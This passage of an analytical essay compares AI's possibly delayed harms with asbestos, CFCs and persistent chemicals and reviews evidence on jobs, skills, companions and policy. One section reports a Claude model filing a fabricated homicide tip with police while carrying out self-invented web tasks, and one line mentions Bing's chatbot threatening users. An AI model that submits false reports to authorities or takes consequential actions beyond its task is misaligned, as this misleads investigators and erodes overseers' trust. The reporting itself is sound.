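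Less competition might help, but a company without rivals could still profit from keeping people talking. Closing one company might not solve the problem either. In October, Character.AI planned to sell the platform and to close it only if it received no acceptable bid. If it had closed, its users could have moved to another chatbot, and their safety would have depended on how that one worked.

### Where an intervention would work

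| Case | Equally capable model | Every model meets its specification | No competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model released early | Harm remains | Prevented if the specification covers misuse | Harm less likely |
| NSA outage | Probably remains | Remains | Mostly remains |
| Character.AI | Probably remains | Depends on the specification | May remain |

The first question barely separates these cases, because another model could have played the same part in each. It would matter more if one model had a harmful tendency that other models lacked. The third question separates them only partly, because competition is just one of the pressures that lead people to harm others.

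One commenter on *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* suggested sorting harms by their remedies, using guns as an example. Safety procedures can stop an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop, while school shootings call for better laws and security, and wars for better international relations. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns. Sorting by remedy can still accommodate an AI disaster that has several possible remedies, as the hospital attack does, whereas treating the two hazards as separate kinds of risk forces a choice between them.

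The distinction therefore holds only as a difference in where intervention would work, and this can change for the same harm. Fixing one model prevents the hospital attack only while no other company can build a similar one.

This difference still matters because a government that chooses the wrong place to intervene may achieve nothing. For example, no improvement to GPT-5.6 Sol would have made the NSA's systems restart properly, and more funding for PHP would not help a teenager who depends on a chatbot. The remedies can also depend on each other. Another commenter on Krueger's post argued that reducing structural risk requires people to learn which actions are dangerous and then stop others from taking them. If the dangerous action is releasing a particular model, a regulator would first have to test that model.

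## Past hazards whose harm appeared late

Testing a model before release can reveal only the harms that would appear during the test, and some harms take decades. Most people who started work in an asbestos factory in 1900 would have seemed healthy a year later. Krueger likens AI to climate change, and other writers have compared it to asbestos and to persistent industrial chemicals. In all of these cases a long time passes between a cause and an effective remedy. That time has four parts:

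- Latency is the time between exposure to a hazard and the harm it causes.
- Detection delay is the time between the harm occurring and someone noticing it.
- Attribution delay is the time between noticing the harm and establishing its cause.
- Response delay is the time between establishing the cause and putting an effective remedy in place.

Regular measurement can shorten detection delay, and research can shorten attribution delay. Latency is harder to change because it depends on how the harm develops, such as how long a tumour takes to grow. Response delay depends mostly on money and politics.

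### Asbestos

Companies began mining white asbestos at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers were making more than 100 products from it. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, traces what happened next, mainly in the United Kingdom. Asbestos dust causes asbestosis (a lung disease), lung cancer, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year.

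| | Asbestosis | Lung cancer | Mesothelioma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical latency | 10 years or more | 20–25 years | About 40 years |
| First reports | 1898 | 1930s | 1940s |
| Cause established | 1930 | 1955 | 1960–64 |
| British response | Dust rules, 1931 | Compensation, about 1985 | Full ban, 1998–99 |

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, gave the 1898 warning. A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories now took more care with dust. Nobody checked the man's story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. That year a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1918 insurance companies in the United States and Canada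 were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

The first health study of these workers appeared only in 1930. Merewether and Price, a medical inspector and a factory inspector, examined 363 people and found asbestosis in 66% of those with 20 or more years in the job and in none of those with less than four. A study of recent recruits would therefore have found no asbestosis. The 66% was probably too low, because people who were too ill to work had already left. Gee and Greenberg call a later version of this mistake the "pensioners' party fallacy". In the 1980s, workers pointed to the healthy pensioners at the factory's annual party as proof that asbestos was safe, without counting the workers who had died.

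A rare disease can be easier to link to its cause than a common one. Mesothelioma is normally very rare, so even a few dozen cases stood out. In 1960, Wagner and colleagues reported that 45 of 47 South African patients with the disease had been exposed to asbestos. By 1964, most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause. Lung cancer has another major cause, smoking. German authorities accepted its link with asbestos in 1938, when lung cancer was less common, but the later rise in smoking made the link harder to prove.

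A 1979 study found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about 5, smoking alone by about 10, and the two together by more than 50. For a smoker who worked with asbestos, avoiding the asbestos would have removed about 80% of the risk, and not smoking would have removed about 90%. An asbestos company could therefore truthfully blame cigarettes for a death that its product had also helped cause.

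Companies had another defence, which Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". By the time researchers had shown that the dust of the 1930s caused cancer, factories had become cleaner, so managers could say that the findings described conditions that no longer existed. They might have been right, but finding out would take another 20 to 40 years, and by then factories would have changed again.

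The longest avoidable delay came after scientists had settled the question. British inspectors brought only two prosecutions under the 1931 rules before 1969, and the rules did not cover people who installed or used asbestos, some of whom breathed in more dust than factory workers. Britain's full ban came about 35 years after experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma. Most uses of asbestos had substitutes by the 1970s, and some American oil refineries had used mineral wool since the 1940s. But asbestos cartels hindered the substitutes, and asbestos was cheap because its makers did not pay for most of the illness it caused. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented 34,000 of an expected 52,600 cases. Greenpeace is a campaigning organisation, but one would expect a large effect if each year of use adds cases 40 years later.

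### Chlorofluorocarbons

Scientists can propose the cause of a harm before anyone notices the harm. From the 1930s, manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. Ozone shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. At the time, nobody had observed any loss of ozone from CFCs.

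In the late 1970s, ozone over Antarctica began to fall sharply each spring. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported the fall in May 1985 and suggested chlorine as the cause. Detection therefore took about seven years, even though satellites were measuring ozone over the continent throughout.

In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who work at NASA, explain why the agency took so long to detect the hole. Models predicted that the world would lose only about 1% of its ozone per decade, and that the loss would first be visible about 40 km up. Instruments on a satellite launched in 1978 deteriorated within a year and could no longer measure changes that small. Data processing also ran about nine months late, so NASA had no results for October 1983 until June 1984. The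 software then flagged many Antarctic readings as unreliable because they were lower than it could handle.

Staff noticed this within hours and compared the readings with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole. The station's values were normal, about twice as high as the satellite's, but they later proved wrong, probably because of an operator's error. Correct measurements from October 1984 agreed with the satellite's, and the team submitted a conference abstract that December. Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own colleagues, but these dates are evidence against the popular story that NASA found the low values only after reading the British paper.

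The British discovery also depended on luck. In the early 1980s, the British Antarctic Survey considered ending the ozone measurements at its Halley station to save money, since nothing seemed to be changing.

Governments then acted before they knew the cause of the ozone hole. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs and related chemicals (*Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences*, 2013). According to Open University teaching material, nobody yet had evidence linking the ozone hole to CFCs, or definite examples of damage to people or ecosystems. Later agreements turned the limits into a phase-out.

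Harm can continue long after a remedy is adopted. Some CFCs stay in the air for more than a century, according to *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, from the American atmospheric agency NOAA. In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066, nearly 80 years after the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

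Nobody can judge the remedy from a single year either. The 2025 ozone hole was one of the least severe in more than two decades, according to WMO (2026). NOAA (2026) reports that the weather caused a greater ozone loss this year, although the long-term recovery is still on track. Tracking that recovery takes decades of steady measurement, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to do this is disappearing.

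### Slow hazards with a specific source

Few things people have made did their harm more slowly than asbestos and CFCs, but each was an identifiable product that a government could ban. How long a harm takes to appear doesn't determine whether its source is specific, such as one product, or diffuse, meaning spread across the actions of many people and institutions.

| | Harm appears fast | Harm appears slowly |
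|---|---|---|
| Specific source | An explosion | Asbestos, CFCs |
| Diffuse source | A bank run | Carbon dioxide emissions |

A bank run can destroy a bank in days, although no single depositor causes it. How quickly harm appears therefore does not show whether a hazard is systemic or comes from the failure of one component.

As with the AI cases, the useful difference between carbon dioxide and CFCs is where an intervention would work. A few companies made CFCs to sell, and they could make something else. Carbon dioxide is also a single substance, but it is a by-product of heating, transport, farming and most of industry, so reducing it means changing all of these.

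CFCs were a specific source of diffuse harm. The extra ultraviolet light they let through causes somewhat more skin cancer among millions of people, none of whom could trace a tumour to CFCs. Someone who looked only at the victims might have mistaken this for a systemic hazard and missed the simplest remedy, which was to stop using the chemicals. Similarly, if some teenagers turn out to be worse off after ten years with AI companions, the cause could still be one feature of one product.

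However, a long delay can make a specific hazard harder to remove. Asbestos use began in a few mines and factories. By the time governments banned it, builders had put it into walls, boilers and pipes across the world, and removing it safely costs billions. Companies and workers had also come to depend on it. Gee and Greenberg describe an alliance between employers who needed profits and workers who needed wages, which was not in the workers' long-term interest.

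### Why governments agreed on ozone sooner than on climate

In *Ozone and climate governance*, Grundmann (2018) compares ozone with climate change to dispute the usual account of the Montreal Protocol, in which scientists presented a united view and governments listened.

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production | Every country and most industries |
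| Substitutes | Becoming available at low cost | No single replacement for fossil fuels |
| Cost of change | Small | High |
| Science | Serious study from the early 1970s, with no consensus on the observed losses when countries signed | Studied since the 19th century, with the amount of warming still uncertain |
| Agreement | Binding limits 13 years after the first warning | A convention in 1992, modest binding cuts for some countries in 1997, voluntary pledges in 2015 |

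Scientific knowledge does not explain why governments acted on ozone before climate change. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air continuously since 1958, whereas most direct measurements of the ozone layer date from the 1980s or later. An international panel reported that ozone was declining worldwide in 1988, a year after the Montreal Protocol was agreed, and its members still did not agree on the cause.

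Grundmann gives more weight to commerce. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1977, and shoppers switched to roll-on deodorants and pump sprays, which companies already knew how to make. American CFC producers complained that the ban gave their European rivals an unfair advantage. In 1986 they began to support international controls, which would bind the Europeans too, while European producers still objected that the science was uncertain. Both groups had access to the same research, so the research alone cannot explain why they disagreed.

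Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the treaty, takes the other side. He calls science and scientists "the indispensable element" in its success, because without a few curious researchers in the 1970s the world would have learned of the danger too late. The two positions are compatible. The science was necessary, since nobody would have banned an apparently harmless gas without the 1974 warning, but the long history of climate research shows that science alone is not enough.

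It is harder to tell which of the other differences mattered. Ozone was the easier problem in nearly every respect, so comparing it with climate cannot separate the effect of the number of producers from that of the cost of substitutes. Asbestos was a single material that was known to kill and had workable substitutes, yet Britain took 35 years to ban it. One likely reason is that the asbestos cartels stood to lose from substitutes, while the chemical companies could sell the replacements for CFCs. Methyl bromide, a fumigant that the Montreal Protocol also covers, likewise suggests that it matters who would lose from a switch to substitutes. American farmers said they could not do without it and won years of delay under the same treaty that had dealt quickly with CFCs.

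Grundmann also borrows a distinction from the planning theorists Rittel and Webber. Tame problems have a solution that people can recognise when they reach it, while wicked problems, such as crime, can only be managed. Ozone was a tame problem and climate is a wicked one, so Grundmann wants people to stop talking loosely about "learning from Montreal". But a problem's difficulty can change, because some substitutes appear only after decades of research and subsidy. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from 2023, points out that solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as they do now.

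AI risk resembles ozone depletion in some ways and climate change in others. Only a few companies build frontier models, much as a few companies made most CFCs. But a refrigerator with a different gas still keeps food cold, whereas a developer cannot easily sell a model that writes software equally well but cannot find security flaws. The dangerous ability is often part of what customers are paying for. Once a model is in use across offices, schools and hospitals, many more people would have to change what they do, as with climate change.

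The 2023 essay argues, more hopefully, that AI safety measures will cost a trivial amount compared with the trillions needed to rebuild the world's energy supply. That is plausible for research and testing, but less so for holding back a model or doing without it, because people then give up the business and benefits it would have brought.

### Persistent chemicals and persistent habits

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI to PFAS, a family of very durable synthetic chemicals found in raincoats, food packaging and now human blood. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont noticed that low doses of these chemicals seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and public researchers took decades to catch up. According to the essay, some harms from AI will probably build up in the same way. For example, if a hiring system always ranks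 certain candidates slightly lower, nobody will notice the harm in any single decision, but the effect over a candidate's career could be large.

Several of the old mistakes would be easy to repeat with AI. Suppose a companion chatbot harms some users after five years, and its developer replaces the model every six months. When the evidence arrives, the developer can say it describes a model ten versions old. This is the latency lacuna again, but AI changes much faster than asbestos factories did. Studying only healthy survivors could also mislead people. If a firm surveyed its junior staff about AI, it would miss the people it would have hired without AI.

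Many of the harms people expect from AI, such as anxiety, unemployment and lost skills, are common and have many other causes. They are more like lung cancer than mesothelioma in this respect, so it will probably be hard to prove that AI caused them.

The chemical comparison is weaker for measuring exposure. Regulators often know what a high dose of a chemical does to rats and have to guess what a low dose does to people. Suppose a dose of 100 units causes cancer in one person in ten. If the risk is proportional to the dose, one unit causes cancer in one person in 1,000, or 10,000 people if a population of ten million is exposed. If there is a safe threshold above one unit, a one-unit dose harms nobody. Experts have argued for decades over which assumption to use, but they at least agree on what a dose is, whereas AI has no such unit. Counting hours of use would treat an hour of help with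 algebra the same as an hour with a chatbot that discourages a lonely teenager from seeing friends.

The essay acknowledges that minor changes to a model can alter how safe it is, which makes AI harder to regulate than a fixed list of chemicals. But the ease of changing a model is an advantage when something goes wrong. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for every customer within a day, whereas nobody can recall the CFCs already in the air. The exception is an open-weight model, which the developer has published for anyone to download, because people can keep using their copies whatever the developer decides.

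Changes people make because of an AI model may last much longer than the model. Suppose it takes ten years to train an expert, and firms stop hiring trainees in 2027 because of AI tools, then start again in 2035. The last trainees hired before the break qualify in about 2037 and the next ones in 2045. There are no new experts for eight years, starting two years after the firms resume hiring. Withdrawing the AI tools in 2040 would make the shortage worse, because the firms would then need more experts. A school that has stopped teaching essay-writing, or a ministry that has lost the staff who could check a budget by hand, would face the same difficulty. How long systemic harm lasts after its cause is removed depends on the time needed to rebuild skills and institutions, just as the duration of harm from CFCs depends on how long the chemicals stay in the atmosphere.

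Based on its cases, the European Environment Agency also recommends meeting needs with fewer technological "monopolies" such as asbestos and CFCs, since a society with several ways of doing something can give one up. For AI, that would mean keeping some people and organisations able to work without it, or at least without relying on the same model as others.

These histories are also a biased guide to AI, because people remember asbestos and CFCs for early warnings that proved right. Shortly before Molina and Rowland published their warning about CFCs, other scientists worried that exhaust from supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer, but later research did not support this. Even the CFC models, which were right about the chemical, predicted a slow, slight loss of ozone around the world, when the worst damage was sudden, severe and over Antarctica. Because these cases were chosen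 for warnings that came true, they cannot show how often such warnings are false, or how much weight a new one deserves before any harm has appeared.

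## What can be inferred while little harm has been observed

If people have observed little harm from a technology, it may be safe, or the harm may not have had time to appear. How reassuring the lack of observed harm should be depends on how fast use is growing, how long the harm takes to develop and how likely anyone is to notice it.

### How much of the harm should be visible by now

Suppose each hour of use eventually causes the same small amount of harm, which appears L years later, and use has been growing at a steady rate g. Total use up to year t is then proportional to e^(gt). The harm visible in year t comes only from use up to year t − L, which is proportional to e^(g(t − L)). Dividing the visible harm by all the harm that past use will eventually cause gives:

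Visible share = e^(g(t − L)) / e^(gt) = e^(−gL)

If use doubles every year, g is about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. With a latency of five years, the visible share is 1/32, or about 3%. For every 100 cases that have appeared, another 3,100 will follow even if everyone stops using the product today. If use grows by 5% a year and the latency is twenty years, the visible share is about 38%, and about 165 more cases will follow for every 100. A much smaller share of the harm is visible in the first case, despite the shorter latency, because most of the use is so recent.

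| Yearly growth in use | Visible after 1-year latency | 5-year latency | 20-year latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 78% | 38% |
| 20% | 83% | 40% | 3% |
| 100% | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |

AI use cannot keep doubling forever. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), so the number of users could double only about three more times before reaching the world's population. Hours per user could grow for longer. If use doubled every year and then levelled off, the visible share of a harm with a five-year latency would rise from 3% to about 22% in the five years after the levelling off.

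Latency also varies from person to person. Suppose half the harm takes one year to appear and half takes nine. The average is still five years, but with yearly doubling about 25% of the harm would be visible instead of 3%. Almost all the visible cases would be ones that took one year, so researchers might conclude that the harm takes about a year and expect far too few cases in the future.

### What an absence of harm proves

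The formula for the visible share assumes that the harm is real. Bayes' rule, which shows how to correctly revise a probability given evidence, helps assess whether it is.

Suppose someone thinks a hazard has a 30% chance of being real, and imagine 100 such hazards, 30 of them real. If each real hazard had a 90% chance of causing noticeable harm by now, 27 of the 30 would have done so. The other 3 would be among the 73 hazards that had caused no noticeable harm, so the chance that any one of those 73 is real would be about 4%. If each real hazard had only a 20% chance of causing noticeable harm by now, 24 real ones would be among the 94 that had caused none, and the chance would be about 26%.

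In general, if p is the starting probability and d is the chance that a real hazard would have shown itself by now:

Probability after silence = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The starting probability is a matter of judgement. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor, who think it meaningless to estimate one for artificial general intelligence because nobody has past data to check it against. But the factor by which the odds change does not depend on the starting point. It depends on d, the chance that harm would have been observed by now if the hazard were real. If d is 90%, seeing no harm cuts the odds that the hazard is real to a tenth of what they were, while if d is 20%, it cuts them by only a fifth. People who disagree about the overall risk could still agree on d.

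The value of d depends on detection as well as latency. Suppose past use of a product will eventually make 1,000 people ill, and 31 of them are ill already. Doctors might well notice 31 cases of a very rare cancer, such as mesothelioma, which asbestos causes, but they would not notice 31 extra cases of anxiety.

When accidents are rare, a period without them can be just as uninformative, even if the harm is immediate. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If each launch had a 4% chance of disaster, nine successes in a row would happen about 69% of the time, so Challenger's record was weak evidence that the tenth launch would be safe.

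### Jobs for young workers

Researchers have more data on the loss of entry-level jobs than on any of the other slower harms that people expect from AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. From the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of this age group in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others.

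Several details fit the idea that AI is responsible. Experienced workers in the same occupations saw no comparable gap. As in the trainee example, firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than losing more of the ones they had. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and did not fall where people mainly use it to help them work. But total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, so there is no sign of mass unemployment.

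Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Trends in exposed and unexposed jobs already differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic (*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, 2026). The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which include few very small firms.

Among young workers, employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to about 9 points, which was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may be hurting graduate jobs. Or AI may mainly affect graduate jobs, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

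Comparisons with earlier downturns give another reason for caution. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used public data to measure how employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries had changed relative to other industries and to older workers. By late 2025, this relative employment had fallen by about 16%. The same calculation for the same industries gives falls of about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession, before generative AI existed.

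In the two earlier downturns, older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs, but they do not seem to have done so in the recent fall. The recent fall is also well outside the range that Meng and Chen found for periods without a recession. But when they shuffled the exposure labels among industries in the same broad sector, a fall this large was not especially unusual, so it may partly reflect trouble in particular sectors.

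The missing jobs have not clearly turned into unemployment either. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June to August 2026, because new graduates look for work in the summer and employers may only now be using enough AI to affect them. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change this. Jobs could still be missing, since a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop is not unemployed. But if the harm is mostly of this kind, it is milder than the headlines about lost jobs suggest.

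Evidence from elsewhere on AI's effect on employment is mixed. The United Nations panel cites Danish studies that found AI had almost no effect on hours, wages or hiring. Bengio and colleagues report a British study in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, particularly of juniors. Few researchers have data on which firms use AI, so most studies measure what it could do in an occupation. This makes it hard to tell whether the firms that slowed junior hiring are the ones that adopted AI.

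### Labour's share of income

If AI were replacing workers throughout an economy, a growing share of national income should eventually go to the owners of capital. Labour's share of American income has declined over the long run, but was already falling markedly in the 2000s, well before generative AI existed.

The argument for gradual disempowerment predicts a further fall in labour's share, but such a fall would not show that AI was the cause. Labour's share also falls when companies with few employees grow faster than others, or when firms raise prices by more than wages. Even if AI were partly responsible, the fall could come from high profits on building data centres and selling chips, without AI replacing any workers. Full automation might have a much larger effect. In one scenario that the United Nations panel cites, labour's share drops from about 60% towards zero, but only once AI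 has automated about 80% of tasks.

### Skills and critical thinking

Early data on skills can look good while the skills are getting worse. The panel describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. While practising mathematics, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without AI, and students with a tutor that gave only hints and guided steps did 127% better. Students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed in a later assessment, but the hint-giving tutor reduced this problem.

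A school that looked only at the practice scores would have concluded that the ordinary chatbot helped. Because the tools were assigned at random, the experiment is good evidence that the chatbot caused the difference. But it covers only one school subject and does not show whether the students caught up afterwards.

Professionals may also lose skills when they rely on AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after they began using AI support. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients. It also does not show that patients were harmed, since doctors who still have the AI may find more tumours overall. The loss of skill would matter most if the system failed or missed a kind of tumour that doctors used to catch.

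The evidence on critical thinking is weaker. In a study of 666 people, those who used AI tools more scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical thinking. This may be because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more, and the questionnaire measured people's beliefs about their thinking rather than their ability. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. This shows that people can rely on AI too much during a task, but not that they become worse at thinking without it.

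### Reliance on companions

Evidence is also mixed on AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support. Some of the studies that Bengio and colleagues review link heavy use to loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Others find that companions reduce loneliness or have no measurable effect. The United Nations panel reports that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as human company does.

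OpenAI reports that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and about 0.07% show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. Bengio and colleagues calculate that 0.07% amounts to about 490,000 people.

The figures do not show how many of these people would have been in crisis anyway, since people with existing problems tend to use AI more heavily. Finding out would require comparing them with similar people who do not use AI companions, preferably over several years. Few such studies exist, partly because companions became popular only recently and outside researchers rarely have access to the companies' data.

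The panel estimates that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship. If prolonged use harms some of them, most of the harm from recent use may not have appeared yet. But the short-term benefits are also evidence, and they still count even if harm takes a long time to appear.

### A false tip that went unnoticed

A harmful act can also stay hidden even when it happens quickly. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the police in Philadelphia. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One of the pages had a police tip form.

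The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's instructions forbade the model from creating accounts, entering personal data or making purchases, but not from submitting forms. The tip was marked as spam and was not passed on to investigators. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

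The latency here was close to zero, so the whole wait came from delays in detection and reporting. A count of known incidents in August would have missed this one, even though both the company and the police had received the evidence. The spam label probably prevented harm, but it also left the police with no reason to ask who had written the message.

An absence of reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, even for sudden events. Still, once someone looked, they found a dated message written by a particular model, whereas nobody will find a similar record of a teenager who gradually stopped seeing friends.

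### Whether delay can excuse any missing evidence

Someone who believes that a harm develops slowly can always say that it needs more time to appear. Suppose a researcher predicts that AI companions will damage people's friendships within five years. Five years pass, friendships look much the same, and the researcher changes the prediction to ten years. If the researcher can keep extending the deadline, no result could ever count against the claim.

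By Bayes' rule, the absence of observed harm never makes a hazard more likely. Assuming a long latency can therefore at best leave the hazard's probability roughly where it started. Researchers need other evidence to justify that starting probability, such as an experiment or a well-understood mechanism. The 1974 warning about CFCs, for example, was based on chemistry.

Anyone who makes a serious claim about delayed harm should also name early signs of it and the dates by which they should appear. If AI is going to cause a shortage of experts, the hiring of juniors should fall first, mainly where AI does their work. About five years later, employers should find fewer people with five years' experience and have to pay them relatively more. If AI use keeps growing and this has not happened by the mid-2030s, the claim should lose most of its credibility.

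An early sign can be informative even if it has other possible causes. Suppose junior hiring has an 80% chance of falling if the hazard is real, and a 30% chance if it is not, because of events such as recessions. If we start with a 30% chance that the hazard is real, a fall in hiring raises this to about 53%, and no fall lowers it to about 11%. Waiting for the shortage itself would be much less useful. If a real hazard had only a 20% chance of producing a shortage by now, not seeing one would lower the probability only from 30% to 26%.

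Some of these indicators already exist. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that tracks monthly employment by age and AI exposure. By the measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer, the gap for young workers grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, as we would expect if AI were the cause.

Researchers should also choose their measure before they see the results, because with enough measures, one will usually move in the expected direction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues emphasised a different estimate in earlier versions of their study, but they reduced this problem by applying the new measure to the old data. Meng and Chen chose the two periods for their survey comparison in advance. They found that young workers' relative employment in exposed occupations barely changed between November 2022 and June 2025,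 but was about 12% lower between July 2025 and September 2026. That is consistent with a delayed effect, but the fall shrinks to about 2% when every combination of occupation and state counts equally.

Optimists can also use delay to excuse a lack of evidence for their view. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that payroll statistics record job losses promptly but new work late, because a new business may take years to find customers and hire staff. In the paper's model, a sudden improvement in AI immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6%. If the same improvement is spread over seven years, hours fall by only about a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years.

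American payroll data up to early 2026 show no link between an industry's exposure to AI and either kind of change. Esposito and Zhang, who work at the AI company micro1, acknowledge that this is consistent with both their model and AI having no effect on payrolls. They therefore propose tracking new work before it reaches payrolls. Some studies find 10% to 20% more business formation in industries where AI can help founders. If those businesses still employ hardly anyone after several years, the optimists should change their minds too.

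### Deciding before the evidence arrives

Governments have to make many decisions about AI before these tests are complete, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may adopt rules that do not work and are hard to remove, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The United Nations panel, which Bengio co-chairs, adds that the evidence may come too late to use.

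Casper and colleagues argue that waiting is an especially poor choice because the evidence will not accumulate by itself. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users after its release in 2023, and the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what they can easily measure. For example, it is much easier to test whether a model openly insults a group than whether it subtly associates that group with worse jobs.

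Money may also influence the evidence. Technology companies publish much of the research on AI, and in one survey, most academic computer scientists had at some point worked for these companies or taken their funding. Casper and colleagues compare this with the tobacco industry, which funded research and then called for more of it whenever anyone proposed a rule. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but a call for more evidence does not by itself show that a company is hiding something, because companies also ask for more evidence when a danger is imaginary.

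Most usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules, such as a ban on selling an AI system for a certain use, limit what developers may do with the system. Process rules, such as requirements to register large models, report serious incidents or let outsiders assess the risks, govern how developers work. Casper and colleagues think weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence, though they accept that it can also justify postponing a substantive rule.

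This puts them closer to their opponents than the title of their paper suggests. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which they criticise most directly, calls for a high standard of evidence only where a policy is "highly committal", and a duty to report incidents is much less committal than a ban. The two sides disagree mostly about how soon to start and how far to trust companies in the meantime.

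Casper and colleagues also argue that every developer should have to document its risks, so that careful developers aren't at a legal disadvantage. Lawyers sometimes advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's email about a defect can later help someone sue. A company that keeps no records may then be safer in court than one that investigates.

Critics object that such duties would burden developers and could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded people to adopt them. The first reply is convincing for large companies but less so for small ones, which may have made no such promises. The second depends on officials reading the documents carefully, which they may not do if hundreds arrive every year.

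A bigger limitation is that most of their 15 proposals concern the developers of frontier models. These developers could supply good evidence about what a model can do, and their monitoring reports might show how people use it. But they do not know which workers their customers have stopped hiring, or how well a doctor performs with the software switched off. Meng and Chen conclude that settling the question about young workers requires employers' records of hiring, departures and AI use.

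## Whether delayed harm argues for slower or faster adoption

Employers' records can show what AI does to junior hiring only if some employers already use AI. Slowing adoption therefore also slows the evidence if people learn about harm mainly from use. If they learn mainly from research and the passage of time, they can wait, and may learn the truth before they depend on the technology. Economists have modelled both cases and reached different conclusions about how fast to adopt.

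### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it seem less likely, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched.

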